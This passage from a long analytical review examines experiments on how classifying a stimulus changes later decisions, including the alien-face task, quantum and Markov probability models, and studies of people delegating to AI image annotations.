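| 70% (second experiment) | Mostly bad | 60% | 69% | 40% | +3 points | +4 points |
| 70% (second experiment) | Mostly good | 37% | 58% | 28% | −3 points | 0 |
| 60% (third experiment) | Mostly bad | 62% | 67% | 41% | +6 points | +3 points |
| 60% (third experiment) | Mostly good | 39% | 57% | 30% | −2 points | 0 |
| 80% (third experiment) | Mostly bad | 64% | 81% | 30% | +4 points | 0 |
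| 80% (third experiment) | Mostly good | 33% | 72% | 19% | −7 points | +1 point |

The labels changed how often people attacked. In the second experiment, a label that agreed with the face moved the attack rate by 9 points, from 60 to 69 per cent for a mostly-bad face and from 37 to 28 for a mostly-good one. A label that contradicted the face moved it by 20 or 21 points. The effects in the last two columns are much smaller because they are totals, in which the increase after "bad" and the decrease after "good" largely cancel out.

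Wang and Busemeyer added these trials to test whether people treat their own answer as if somebody had told them the truth. If so, they should act the same way after saying "bad" as after reading it. But in the second experiment, they attacked 61 per cent of mostly-bad faces after calling them bad themselves, and 69 per cent when the computer called them bad. For mostly-good faces, the figures were 53 and 58 per cent.

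Fisher, Houpt and colleagues point out in *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models* that people generally acted more decisively on the computer's label than on their own. The exception was a mostly-bad face labelled good, which people attacked 37 per cent of the time when they had classified it themselves and 40 per cent when the computer had.

But people's own answers also had a large influence. They attacked 61 per cent of the mostly-bad faces they had called bad and only 37 per cent of those they had called good, although attacking was rewarded equally in both cases. Some of this gap might exist even if people were not asked to classify the face, since a person inclined to see a face as good may also be inclined to spare it. The rest would be mild double counting, in which people classify a face from its appearance and then treat that classification as further evidence.

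### The same gap from better and worse choices

In trials with a supplied label, even a perfect player can depart from the law of total probability, so a departure is not necessarily a mistake.

Without a label, the perfect player attacks every mostly-bad face. With a label, this player attacks only the 60 per cent that the computer calls bad, so the interference effect is 100 − 60 = +40 points. For mostly-good faces, the perfect player attacks none without a label and 40 per cent with one, which gives −40 points. The students' effects have the same signs but are far smaller. The effect shows only that people act differently when they have the label, as they should.

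The rewards support the same conclusion. Given the attack rates in the second experiment, students would earn a reward on about 51 per cent of action-only trials. With the computer's label, they would earn one on about 56 per cent of trials for mostly-bad faces and 57 per cent for mostly-good ones. Someone who always followed the label would earn a reward on 70 per cent of trials.

Classifying a mostly-bad face for oneself changed the total by about as much, 4 points compared with 3, but it left people slightly worse off because it led them to attack less often when attacking was the better choice. They lost about one reward per 300 such faces. Even the 9-point effect of 2009 would mean losing less than one reward per 100. The size of an interference effect therefore does not show whether the change in behaviour was useful or slightly harmful.

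An effect on the labelled trials is also to be expected simply because the computer and the students called faces bad at different rates. The computer called 60 per cent of mostly-bad faces bad, while the students, left to themselves, called 76 per cent of them bad. Suppose that on action-only trials the students classified silently at their usual rate and then acted exactly as they would on the computer's label. They would attack about 62 per cent of these faces, compared with 57 per cent on the labelled trials, a gap of 5 points without any interference between one thought and another. For this reason, even the Markov models that Wang and Busemeyer tested, in which people move step by step from a category to an action, predict an effect when the computer supplies the label, though not when people classify for themselves.

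The students' mistake, if they made one, was to give the label too little weight. Once the computer has stated the group, the shape of the face no longer affects the reward. Yet in the second experiment, students who read "bad" attacked 69 per cent of mostly-bad faces and only 58 per cent of mostly-good ones. Wang and Busemeyer suggest that attacking a face of the "bad" type may feel more justified, as with a stereotype. The students behaved more like the radiologists who gave an AI's reading too little weight than like an operator with automation bias.

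In the third experiment, when the better action was rewarded 80 per cent of the time, the effect of self-classification on mostly-bad faces disappeared, but the effects of the computer's label remained. Perhaps people rely on their own classification mainly when the right action is unclear. The evidence for this comes from one group of 137 students, and the original effect is small enough that it might not appear in a single group.

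### Replications and failures

Several studies have reproduced the basic pattern. Robert Nosofsky repeated Wang and Busemeyer's second experiment with 18 people and more practice. For mostly-bad faces, he found an effect of 11 points when people classified the faces themselves and 4 points when they were given the label. He found no effect for mostly-good faces. *Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology* (2014) reports attack rates of 62 per cent without classification and 56 per cent with it for mostly-bad faces, and 37 and 36 per cent for mostly-good faces. Liu and Townsend (2021), in *Inter-relationship of categorization and decision in a two-stage paradigm*, observed the effect again in a version of the task for which they also analysed response times.

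Another group varied the skin tone, gender and age of the faces, none of which affected the right answer. According to *The effects of categorization and decision-making of Lorks and Adoks*, this did not change the pattern.

All of these experiments used faces, and people bring strong associations to faces. For this reason, *Evaluating the Generalizability of Diverse Models of Interference Effects* (Borghetti, Fisher and colleagues) proposed a test with non-human stimuli. The evidence also comes from a fairly small circle of researchers, many of them connected with Indiana University. As late as 2023, *Integrating Categorization and Decision-Making* (Zheng, Busemeyer and Nosofsky) stated that few studies had examined how the two processes interact.

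Results from related tasks are more mixed. In one such task, from 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people whether they would repeat a gamble. Of those who learned that they had won the first round, 69 per cent said yes, as did 59 per cent of those who learned that they had lost. When people did not know the result, only 36 per cent said yes, although the law of total probability requires a figure between 59 and 69 per cent. Busemeyer and colleagues report that a later series of studies failed to reproduce this finding.

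Results from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with or betray the other, have replicated better. In Shafir and Tversky's original version, 97 per cent of players betrayed an opponent they knew would betray them, 84 per cent betrayed one they knew would cooperate, and 63 per cent betrayed one whose choice they did not know. In a 2006 replication, the corresponding figures were 91, 84 and 66 per cent.

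The direction of the effect can also depend on who takes part. Wang and Busemeyer describe an experiment by Di Nunzio, Bruza and Sitbon in which online workers judged whether news articles were about shipping, with or without first judging whether they were about crude oil. The effect was large and positive for ordinary workers but negative for those whom the platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, ranked as "masters". An average from students may therefore be a poor guide even to the direction of the effect in experienced operators.

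### What participants took the face to be

The task also records one judgement before the action, the answer "good" or "bad". The experiments found a change in people's actions but little sign of one in this judgement. In Wang and Busemeyer's first experiment, people called 20 per cent of mostly-bad faces good when that was the only question, and 21 per cent when they knew that a question about action would follow. For mostly-good faces, the figures were 79 and 78 per cent.

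The researchers did not ask students which category they thought the face belonged to on action-only trials, or whether they believed the label on labelled trials. A student who read "good" and still attacked a mostly-bad face may have doubted the computer, or may have believed it and still expected the Adok to be hostile.

People may not settle which category a face belongs to before they decide what to do about it. Liu and Townsend conclude from response times that, when the task put fewer restrictions on the order, people tended to work on the category and the action in parallel, with each process speeding up the other. If radar operators do the same, an interim judgement such as "this aircraft is hostile" may already reflect a leaning towards firing.

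The supplied label also differs from a machine's advice in two ways that matter for automation bias. It came from the game, so participants had no adviser whose record they could trust or doubt. It was also always correct, so participants could not rely on it too much.

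## Online experiments that add a machine teammate

A machine teammate's answer may be wrong, unlike the label in the face game, so the person has to decide how much to trust it. A 2020 study added such a machine to the face task. A 2024 study replaced the faces with pictures that an AI appeared to have annotated, and asked people how willing they were to let the AI handle such pictures in the future.

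### Faces with a suggested answer

The US National Technical Information Service, an archive of government research, lists *Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* as a 2020 report. The entry names no author or institution. The abstract describes the study's design but gives no results, so the study is useful here mainly for the questions its design could answer.

The researchers recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk and asked them two questions about each of 34 faces, the same number of faces that Townsend and colleagues used. The questions were which category the face belonged to and whether the participant's reaction would be "friendly" or "defensive". Participants answered both questions in one order, both in the reverse order, and each question alone. They then repeated all four arrangements with a machine teammate, which suggested an answer to whichever question came first.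 This made the experiment a 2 × 4 repeated-measures design.

The conditions appear to form four pairs, each with an unassisted and an assisted version:

| Questions the person answers | What the machine suggests | What comparing assisted with unassisted trials would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category only | A category | The interim shift |
| Category, then reaction | A category | Whether a suggested category also changes the action |
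| Reaction only | A reaction | The direct effect of recommending an action |
| Reaction, then category | A reaction | Whether a recommended action changes the category the person reports afterwards |

*Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology* describes three kinds of trial for the original task. The unassisted trials include all three, so they would give the usual interference effect. The assisted trials would not show whether a machine makes that effect larger or smaller, because the machine suggests a reaction on the "reaction only" trials and a category on the "category, then reaction" trials.

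Order effects raise a similar difficulty, because the order of two questions can change the answers even when no machine is involved. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2025) cites a 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first, and the results differed by 15 percentage points. In the face study, the unassisted trials with both questions would show whether order matters by itself. On the assisted trials, reversing the questions also changes the machine's role from classifying to advising on action, so a difference could come from the order or from the new role.

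The last pair in the table could test whether advice about an action can change a person's reading of the situation, which the original face task could not. It would be evidence of such a change if participants more often called a face hostile after the machine had recommended "defensive". But people might also choose a category that justified the reaction they had just given, so the researchers would need to compare participants who gave the same reaction with and without the machine. Even then, the two groups might have started with different beliefs.

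### Believing the machine or repeating its answer

The "category, then reaction" trials could help show whether people who repeat the machine's answer believe it. Suppose 100 people judge a face without help. Sixty call it hostile, and 54 of those choose to be defensive. The other 40 call it friendly, but four of them also choose to be defensive, so 58 people are defensive in all.

Now the machine suggests "hostile", and 75 people give that answer, an interim shift of 15 points. If the 15 extra people believe their answer and act like the others who gave it, 90 per cent of them will be defensive, and the total will rise to about 70. If they only repeated the machine's answer and still think the face is friendly, one or two of them will be defensive, and the total will stay at 58.

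The reaction is only indirect evidence of belief. Someone who goes from 30 to 60 per cent sure that a face is hostile may still think a friendly reaction is worth the risk, so an unchanged total would not prove that people had merely repeated the answer. A higher total would not prove that they believed it, because reading "hostile" could bring a defensive reaction to mind without changing what the person thinks of the face. This is one way to understand the priming that the 2020 abstract mentions as a possibility. Asking participants how sure they were of the category would have separated these cases better than asking them to choose between two words.

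The 2020 design appears not to have included trials in which the machine named a category and the person chose only a reaction. Wang and Busemeyer had similar trials, but the game supplied the category instead of a teammate. Without such trials, the researchers could not tell whether a suggested category was enough to change people's reactions or whether people also had to state a category themselves.

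### Limits of the 2020 design

According to the abstract, participants repeated the process with the machine added, which suggests that the assisted trials came second. If so, any difference between the unassisted and assisted trials could also come from practice or boredom. The 2009 face experiment had a similar problem because its action-only trials all came in the last block.

On assisted trials, participants had to acknowledge the suggestion before they could continue, so they probably noticed it, but they also had an extra step and more time with the face. To separate the effects of the suggestion and the pause, the unassisted trials would need a message without advice that participants also had to acknowledge. The abstract's wording implies that participants gave their own answer after acknowledging the suggestion. If acknowledging it replaced answering, the assisted trials recorded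 no interim judgement.

The abstract also does not state how often the machine was right or whether participants knew this, so even a large interim shift would not be evidence of distortion.

The sample is also small for detecting an interference effect. With 119 people as variable as Wang and Busemeyer's, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points either way, so the study would miss a real effect of 3.5 points, the average effect they found for mostly-bad faces, about half the time. The direct effect of a suggestion could be much easier to detect. In the earlier experiments, a label that contradicted the face often changed the attack rate by 20 points or more, though those participants had good reason to believe the label.

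The precision of each person's results depends on how many faces they saw. If every participant saw all 34 faces in all eight conditions, each judged 272 faces and gave 408 answers, which is a lot for an online survey. If the researchers divided the faces among the conditions, each participant saw about four per condition, too few to draw firm conclusions about any one person.

The abstract's remarks about command are also conjectures. One is that communication between the person and the machine adds time to the command and control process, which is plausible because participants had an extra message to read and acknowledge. Another is that giving the human less information could reduce the team's situational awareness. The study does not seem to have tested this, because individuals looked at faces and the machine added a suggestion without taking any information away.

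### A military version without participants

*A Probabilistic Perspective of Human-Machine Interaction* (Canan, Demir and Kovacic, 2022) moved the face task into a military setting, but only as a thought experiment. An analyst called Alice watches a distant planet for the US Space Force with an AI decision aid called iDecide. "Beko" aliens are likely to attack and "Keko" aliens are likely to be friendly, but the two can look alike. iDecide advises Alice on the aliens' category, and she tells the ground forces to attack or withdraw.

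In one version, Alice orders a withdrawal without consulting iDecide or the common operating picture. In the other, she consults both, concludes that the alien is a Beko, and orders the same withdrawal. According to Canan and colleagues, the important difference is that she has settled the alien's category only in the second version. But in that version she has also received the machine's advice and the information in the common operating picture, so an experiment comparing the two versions could not separate the effect of settling the category from the effect of the added information on her decision.

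In the same paper, Canan and colleagues conclude that replacing a human adviser with a computer can increase a person's uncertainty. They base this on a simulation of a woman called Lisa, who fears she has Lyme disease and either reads web pages or visits a doctor. Her simulated belief swings back and forth more when she reads web pages. They chose the starting beliefs and a number representing indecision, which they set at 0.20 for Lisa and zero for the web page. They acknowledge that this choice determines the size of the largest swings, about 0.2. They also gave the doctor different starting values from the web page, so the two simulations differ in more than whether the adviser is human. They present the paper as a position rather than an experiment, and it should not count as evidence of how people respond to machines.

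### Pictures annotated by an AI

In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) of the Naval Postgraduate School report an experiment with 192 participants. Of these, 149 came from Mechanical Turk and 43 were students at a graduate school for military officers. The paper combines the results for both groups, so readers cannot tell whether the officers behaved differently.

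Participants acted as imagery analysts. Each saw 21 pictures in which a simulated AI had classified and counted objects. All the pictures were ambiguous, either because the scene was unclear or because the annotations overlapped and could hide details.

The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI's annotation, an answer Humr and Canan call an intermediate judgement. The other group only had to acknowledge the annotation. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI. Delegating meant the AI would catalogue such a picture as marked, for faster processing in future.

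The rating stage lasted from 5 to 35 seconds, in 5-second steps, and participants could not move on early. The experiment therefore did not measure how quickly they made up their minds.

The AI's annotations were correct 48 per cent of the time. Participants did not know this and saw no confidence figures. They were told that the annotations came from several AI systems, but could not tell which system had produced each one. Humr and Canan wanted to keep participants from learning how reliable the AI was during the task, so that they could study trust separately from reliability.

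The researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no decisions by counting any rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate. The last column of the results table gives the interference effect, calculated from the unrounded figures. A negative value means that people who judged the annotation delegated more often.

| Length of rating stage | Agreed with the AI | Delegated after agreeing | Delegated after disagreeing | Delegated, all who judged | Delegated, all who acknowledged | Interference effect |
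| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 71% | 60% | 14% | 46.4% | 41.2% | −5.2 points |
| 10 seconds | 85% | 71% | 21% | 63.4% | 61.0% | −2.5 points |
| 15 seconds | 62% | 62% | 21% | 46.5% | 45.6% | −1.0 points |
| 20 seconds | 68% | 60% | 24% | 48.8% | 49.3% | +0.5 points |
| 25 seconds | 86% | 72% | 29% | 66.0% | 61.8% | −4.2 points |
| 30 seconds | 83% | 71% | 16% | 62.1% | 59.4% | −2.7 points |
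| 35 seconds | 79% | 67% | 13% | 55.8% | 52.6% | −3.2 points |

People who had judged the annotation delegated more often at six of the seven lengths. On average they delegated 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.0 per cent for people who had only acknowledged it. Humr and Canan describe this as a boost to trust and as a violation of the law of total probability.

### Whether the gap is more than chance

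The "violation" is the difference between the two groups' delegation rates, and two randomly chosen groups will almost always differ a little. In the abstract, Humr and Canan report violations at all seven lengths, but in the results they report them at most lengths. The abstract is correct if any difference counts as a violation, but that would include the half-point difference at 20 seconds, which is in the opposite direction to the rest.

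The paper reports no significance tests for these gaps, but the variation expected from chance can be roughly estimated. If the 192 people were split evenly into two groups and each rated three pictures at each length, each group gave 288 ratings per length. Chance alone would then often produce gaps of up to about 8 points in either direction. The largest gap in the table, 5.2 points, is within that range.

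Combining all seven lengths reduces the margin to about 3 points, still slightly more than the average gap of 2.6. This calculation understates the margin, because it treats each rating as if it came from a different person. Some people are more willing to delegate than others, and probably remain so from one picture to the next. If the judgement group happened to include a few more of these people, it would delegate more at most or all of the seven lengths. Six gaps in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. In the face task, each person took part both with and without classifying, so differences between people did not cause this problem.

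So the table is consistent with either a small real effect or none. The original ratings contain more information than the yes-or-no version, and a model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person might give a clearer result.

The table also cannot show how the length of the rating stage affected delegation. Agreement with the AI ranged from 62 to 86 per cent across the different lengths, too much to be chance. Yet people agreed or disagreed before the rating stage began, so its length is unlikely to have caused the differences. The most likely explanation is that the pictures used with the different lengths were not equally convincing. Delegation in the two groups also rose and fell together, with low rates at 5, 15 and 20 seconds and high rates at 10, 25 and 30, as one would expect if both groups were responding to the same pictures.

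### The threshold of 75

A cut-off can exaggerate small changes and hide large ones. A person whose rating goes from 74 to 76 counts as having switched to delegating, while one whose rating goes from 20 to 70 counts as unchanged.

Humr and Canan chose 75 partly because the ratings fell into two clusters, with many above 55. They also cite studies in which people trusted an AI or robot only when it performed correctly about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. This second reason is weak because a robot's success rate and a person's rating of how likely they are to delegate are different quantities, even though both run from 0 to 100. Someone who requires a robot to work 75 per cent of the time could rate their likelihood of delegating to it at 60 or 95.

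But they do not seem to have picked the threshold of 75 to make the effect look large, since they report bigger violations at 50 and 60. The choice of threshold therefore affects the size of the gap but not whether there is one. Comparing the full spread of ratings in the two groups would be more informative, because it would show whether judging the annotation raised most people's ratings slightly or a few people's ratings a lot.

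### Why judging might increase delegation

If the effect is real, an ordinary explanation would be that people agree with the AI more readily when they have to answer. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to choose "agree" when a question offers it. After agreeing, they may give a higher delegation rating to be consistent.

The figures are consistent with this. At 5 seconds, people delegated 60 per cent of the time after agreeing with the annotation and 14 per cent after disagreeing. Suppose that people who only acknowledged the annotation silently agreed or disagreed, and then delegated at these same rates. To produce their actual delegation rate of 41 per cent, they would have to have silently agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent in the group that had to answer. Averaged over all seven lengths, they would have to have silently agreed about 71 per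 cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the group that had to answer.

No rate of silent classification could explain the gap in the 2009 face experiment. In the AI experiment, however, the rate for people who only acknowledged the annotation falls between the "agree" and "disagree" rates at every length. Humr and Canan then fitted a quantum model to the ratings, but these totals can be explained without one.

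The gap is also in the opposite direction to the gaps for mostly-bad faces in the experiments listed in *A quantum dynamic belief model to explain the interference effects of categorization* (2017). This difference means little, however, because counting "withdraw" responses instead of "attack" responses would reverse the gap's sign.

Attention is another possible explanation. A person has to compare the annotation with the picture to agree or disagree with it, but only has to click to acknowledge it. The two groups may therefore have differed in how carefully they looked, as well as in whether they committed to an answer. A better comparison group would also have to inspect the picture, for example by reporting whether it was taken in daylight, without giving an opinion on the AI.

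The distinction matters in practice because many systems ask an operator to confirm a machine's classification, partly as a safeguard. If having to say "agree" makes people more willing to hand later decisions to the machine, confirmation could increase reliance on one that is wrong half the time. The evidence for this effect is too weak to count against confirmation steps, but it is worth testing before anyone assumes that these steps encourage independence.

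### What delegation shows about awareness

Humr and Canan use delegation as a stand-in for trust, which researchers have also measured with questionnaires, eye movements and skin responses. They cite several authors who hold that delegating a task implies trust. Delegation can reflect trust, but people also delegate dull or unimportant work, and the participants' choices had no consequences, since the Mechanical Turk workers received 15 dollars for taking part and the experiment never returned to the pictures they had delegated.

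Delegation shows even less about situational awareness, because someone may read a picture correctly, agree with the AI about it and still want a human to check the next one. Participants' willingness to delegate was related to their belief about the picture, but the two did not always match. Participants who agreed with the AI gave ratings below the threshold about a third of the time, and those who had just disagreed with it still delegated about a fifth of the time.

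The "agree" and "disagree" answers are closer to interim awareness. They show that people accepted at least 54 per cent of the wrong annotations, which deserves more attention than the small gap in delegation. On average, people agreed with about 76 per cent of all annotations, although only 48 per cent were correct. Even if they agreed with every correct one, the remaining 28 points must have come from the 52 per cent that were wrong.

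This may not be automation bias, although it looks like it, because the pictures were ambiguous and people might have made the same mistakes without help. Some annotations also hid details that could have exposed an error, in which case the AI affected what people could see as well as how they interpreted it. Measuring an interim shift would have required showing people the same pictures without annotations and asking what was in them. Instead, everyone saw the AI's answer first, and only half of the participants gave any judgement of it.

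The experiment hid the AI's accuracy from participants, which makes the results harder to judge. Had they known that the AI was wrong more than half the time, they would have had good reason not to delegate to it. Yet annotations that were 48 per cent accurate could still have been useful, because they classified and counted objects, and a guess would often be much less accurate than that. On a yes-or-no question, guessing would do slightly better than the AI. We cannot say how much participants should have relied on the AI without knowing how well people did on their own.

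Humr and Canan warn against applying their findings too widely. Their participants made no consequential decisions and saw only 21 still pictures, whereas a working system may annotate live video. They suggest testing whether the effect of a judgement fades with time, and whether people would answer differently if they lost money for mistakes.

### The 2025 follow-up

The follow-up by Humr and colleagues is a perspective paper that argues for using quantum probability to study human–AI decisions. It cites the 2024 result as another violation of total probability, similar to those in the face task, but reports no new experiment, so it should not count as a replication.

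It also overstates the earlier findings. Humr and colleagues write that participants in the face task "reversed their behaviors" when they no longer had to classify the faces, but participants attacked most of the mostly-bad faces whether or not they had classified them.

The paper also treats the gap that appears when a computer supplies the category as the same kind of interference effect. But the label in that task was useful information, so even a perfect player would have shown a gap. An analyst who learned something useful from an AI could also act differently from one without an AI, and the law of total probability would fail in the same way.

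## Quantum probability models and their rivals as explanations

Some researchers explain the gaps in the face task by proposing that people's choices follow the probability rules of quantum theory. Humr and colleagues note that this borrows only the mathematics and assumes no quantum process in the brain. The mathematics appeals to them because, in quantum theory, measuring something can change it. Similarly, asking an operator "Is this aircraft hostile?" might create a judgement rather than reveal one the operator had already made. If so, an operator may have no settled interim judgement for a machine to alter until someone asks for one.

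### Adding probabilities or adding amplitudes

The usual alternative is a Markov model, in which a person is always in one definite state and moves between states with fixed probabilities. In this model, someone who sees a face silently categorizes it as good or bad, even if an observer cannot tell which, and then attacks with a probability that depends on the category. The attack rate is therefore the probability of categorizing the face as good and attacking, plus the probability of categorizing it as bad and attacking.

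In this model, stating the category tells the observer which path the person is on but does not change where the path leads, so there should be no interference effect. Wang and Busemeyer prove this for Markov models with any number of states, if the transition probabilities are the same whether or not the person states a category.

In the quantum model, a person who has not stated a category is in a superposition. Neither category is settled, and both can still influence the action. Each path has an amplitude, which is easiest to picture as an arrow whose squared length is the probability of that path. Once the person states a category, only one path remains, so the path probabilities add up as they do in the Markov model. If the person does not state one, the model joins the two arrows end to end and squares the length of the result:

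P(attack) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2 × √(*p*₁ × *p*₂) × cos(angle)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the path probabilities, and the angle is between the arrows. The last term, called the cross term or interference term, is zero when the arrows are at right angles, and the law of total probability then holds. At smaller angles the arrows reinforce each other and the attack rate rises, while at larger angles they partly cancel out.

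The thought experiment about Alice and iDecide illustrates this idea but is not evidence for the model. If Alice gives her order without first deciding which category the alien belongs to, both possibilities contribute to her choice, much as an electron can behave as if it had passed through two slits at once. If she decides the category first, only one possibility remains, as when a physicist puts a detector at one of the slits.

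### Fitting the 2009 result with one angle

For mostly-bad faces in the 2009 experiment, the path through "good" had a probability of 0.082 and the path through "bad" had a probability of 0.518. Their total fell 0.09 short of the attack rate when students only had to choose an action, so the cross term has to supply that amount:

0.09 = 2 × √(0.082 × 0.518) × cos(angle)

This gives a cosine of about 0.22 and an angle of about 77 degrees, so the formula fits the attack rate exactly. But with these path probabilities, some angle would fit any attack rate from about 19 per cent to 100 per cent. The angle was not measured separately, and there is no psychological reason to expect 77 degrees. The mostly-good faces, which showed almost no interference, need an angle of about 88 degrees.

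A stricter test does not depend on the angle. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that quantum models must satisfy a rule called double stochasticity, which Markov models need not satisfy. In the simplest quantum model of the face task, this rule requires the attack rates after "good" and after "bad" to add up to 100 per cent. In Wang and Busemeyer's second experiment, they added up to 98 per cent for mostly-bad faces but only 86 per cent for mostly-good ones. With 286 students, chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 14 points. The simplest quantum model therefore fails this test, even though its angle can account for the interference effect.

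Humr and Canan had the same problem in their delegation experiment. With the 5-second rating stage, for example, the delegation rates after agreeing and after disagreeing add up to only 74 per cent. Like Wang and Busemeyer before them, they switched to a model with more states.

### The belief-action entanglement model

Wang and Busemeyer use a model that Emmanuel Pothos and Busemeyer had developed for the prisoner's dilemma. Its four basic states are the combinations of category and action: good and attack, good and withdraw, bad and attack, bad and withdraw. A person who has seen a face but not yet answered is in a superposition of all four.

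Two influences change the amplitudes as the person considers what to do. The expected rewards favour attacking if the face is bad and withdrawing if it is good. The other influence, which Wang and Busemeyer call entanglement, favours combinations in which belief and action match. If the rewards had no influence and the entanglement parameter were 1, the model would give "good and withdraw" and "bad and attack" a probability of 45 per cent each, and each mismatched combination 5 per cent.

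Entanglement allows the person's view of the category to change while they choose an action. Without it, the paths through "good" and "bad" remain separate and the model produces no interference, even if the person starts in a superposition. So this model can explain the gap only if the category is unresolved and the belief and the action influence each other.

The model also needs unequal rewards, because the interference disappears if attacking a bad face is exactly as attractive as sparing a good one. Wang and Busemeyer therefore required the two to be equally attractive for mostly-good faces but not for mostly-bad ones. Their idea that attacking the "bad" type feels more justified makes this plausible, but they chose the restriction to reproduce the pattern they had already seen. The model assumes the absence of interference for mostly-good faces, so this should not count as a successful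 prediction.

The original prediction does count in the model's favor. Its designers built it for a different task, and it predicted, before Busemeyer and colleagues looked for the effect in 2009, that classifying a face *could* change people's actions.

### Predicting new conditions

A better test is to fit a model's parameters to one set of results and then predict another without changing them. Wang and Busemeyer gave each model five adjustable parameters and fitted them to 12 rates from their second experiment, in which the better action was rewarded 70 per cent of the time. The Markov model fitted these rates better, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.4 percentage points, against 6.1 for the quantum model.

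They then used the same parameters to predict 24 rates from the third experiment, in which the reward rate was 60 or 80 per cent. This time the quantum model did slightly better, with an error of 5.8 points against 6.8. The last two rows of this table show the errors for each reward rate separately, calculated from the published rates.

| Result | Reward rate | Observed | Markov prediction | Quantum prediction |
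| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked a mostly-bad face after calling it bad | 60% | 66% | 55% | 69% |
| Attacked a mostly-bad face after calling it bad | 80% | 75% | 77% | 68% |
| Interference effect of classifying a mostly-bad face | 60% | +3 points | 0 | +2 points |
| Interference effect of classifying a mostly-bad face | 80% | 0 | 0 | +2 points |
| Typical error over all 12 rates | 60% | – | 8.7 points | 4.4 points |
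| Typical error over all 12 rates | 80% | – | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |

The quantum model did better when the reward rate fell to 60 per cent, where the Markov model wrongly predicted that people would become much less decisive. The Markov model did better at 80 per cent, because the quantum model predicted almost no response to the reward rate. The overall result therefore depended largely on how each model turned rewards into choices, which is a separate question from whether people add probabilities or amplitudes. Each model correctly predicted the interference effect for mostly-bad faces once.

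When Wang and Busemeyer fitted both models freely to all 36 rates, the models fit about equally well. The Markov model better described what people did after a category was known, while the quantum model better described the interference effects. These results make the quantum model a credible alternative, but they do not establish that people's beliefs are in a superposition.

### Ordinary ways to produce the gap

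The proof that Markov models cannot produce interference assumes that stating a category does not affect how people choose an action. But having to state a category might make people a little more cautious. If the 2009 students would have attacked mostly-bad faces 9 percentage points more often without having to state a category, whichever category they had in mind, the total attack rate would have been 69 per cent, exactly as observed. In this account, the students always have a definite category in mind.

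*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows in general that models in which people only update their beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot produce interference, but that a classical Markov model can reproduce any interference result if it lets answering a question change the person's state. An interference effect is therefore evidence that answering the question changed the person's state, but not that their view was unresolved beforehand.

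Humr and Canan object that a Markov model cannot be tested if its transition probabilities are free to change between tasks. They are right about a single comparison, because the model could then fit any result, as the quantum model can by adjusting its angle. But a Markov model that specifies how the probabilities change could be tested. For example, if the model assumes that answering makes people more cautious by a fixed amount, a researcher could estimate that amount in one experiment and use it to predict the result of the next.

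*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* also proves that interference implies an order effect. If classifying a face first changes how often people attack, asking the questions in the opposite order should give different results. The 2009 experiment fits this poorly, because the order made almost no difference. In the models discussed so far, a question can affect only the answers that come after it, so students who chose an action before classifying the face should have attacked as often as those who only chose an action, but they attacked about 9 percentage points less often.

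If people classify mentally first, as Busemeyer and colleagues hold, this could save the quantum model. But a superposition could then end without anyone stating an answer, so an experimenter could not tell from the order of the questions whether a participant's view was settled.

Signal detection theory offers a different account, in which the face itself determines both answers. Faces vary along features such as width, and a person draws one boundary between good and bad and another between attack and withdraw. Classifying a face affects the action only if it moves the second boundary. If classifying makes people require stronger evidence before attacking, they will attack less often, as they did with mostly-bad faces.

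Wang and Busemeyer reply that such a shift should also reduce attacks on mostly-good faces, and that people who show a large effect for one type of face should tend to show a large effect for the other. They found no average effect for mostly-good faces, and the correlation between the two effects was slightly negative, at −0.16 in the first experiment. This is good evidence against a simple shift towards caution. But if people also became less consistent on the longer trials, that alone would reduce attacks on mostly-bad faces and increase attacks on mostly-good ones. Caution would reduce both, so the two changes together could lower the rate for mostly-bad faces and leave the rate for mostly-good ones unchanged. The weakness of this explanation is that it uses two adjustable quantities to explain two averages.

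Attention is another possible explanation, since people asked to classify a face may look at it more carefully. Wang and Busemeyer point out that closer attention should help people recognise mostly-bad faces as bad and so attack them more often, but participants attacked them less often. Their argument does not rule out that the extra time on these trials made people more hesitant.

People may also feel committed to an answer once they have given it, but this fits the 2024 delegation experiment better than the face experiment. Students called about four in five mostly-bad faces bad, so acting consistently with their answers should have increased attacks overall. In the delegation experiment, people who had to agree or disagree with the AI delegated slightly more often, though that difference may not be real. Evidence of commitment would not necessarily count against the entanglement model,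 which already includes a pull towards consistency. Wang and Busemeyer base this pull on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs.

Another possible explanation is that people in the face task settle on the most likely category and ignore the others, even when nobody asks for a category. Wang and Busemeyer describe experiments in which participants often did this when inferring an object's features. If so, people should treat every mostly-bad face as bad. In the first two experiments of 2016, they attacked 59 and 60 per cent of mostly-bad faces without classifying them, very close to the 58 and 61 per cent they attacked after calling them bad. But the same habit should have reduced attacks on mostly-good faces by about 3 or 4 points when people did not classify them, and it did not.

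*A quantum dynamic belief model to explain the interference effects of categorization* adds an explicit state of uncertainty to "good" and "bad", and also reproduces the effect. *A Negation Quantum Decision Model to Predict the Interference Effect in Categorization* (2021) lists several more models, including a Markov model based on evidence theory, which lets a person assign some belief to "good or bad" without dividing it between the two. Because so many models can reproduce the same few averages, another good fit does little to help researchers choose between them.

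### Beliefs that change over time

Quantum and Markov models differ more clearly in how they describe a belief that develops over time. In an analogy Humr and Canan take from earlier work, belief in a Markov model is like sand that the wind gradually piles up against a wall, while belief in a quantum model is like water that flows back after the wind pushes it against the wall. A quantum model can therefore describe someone who keeps wavering between two answers.

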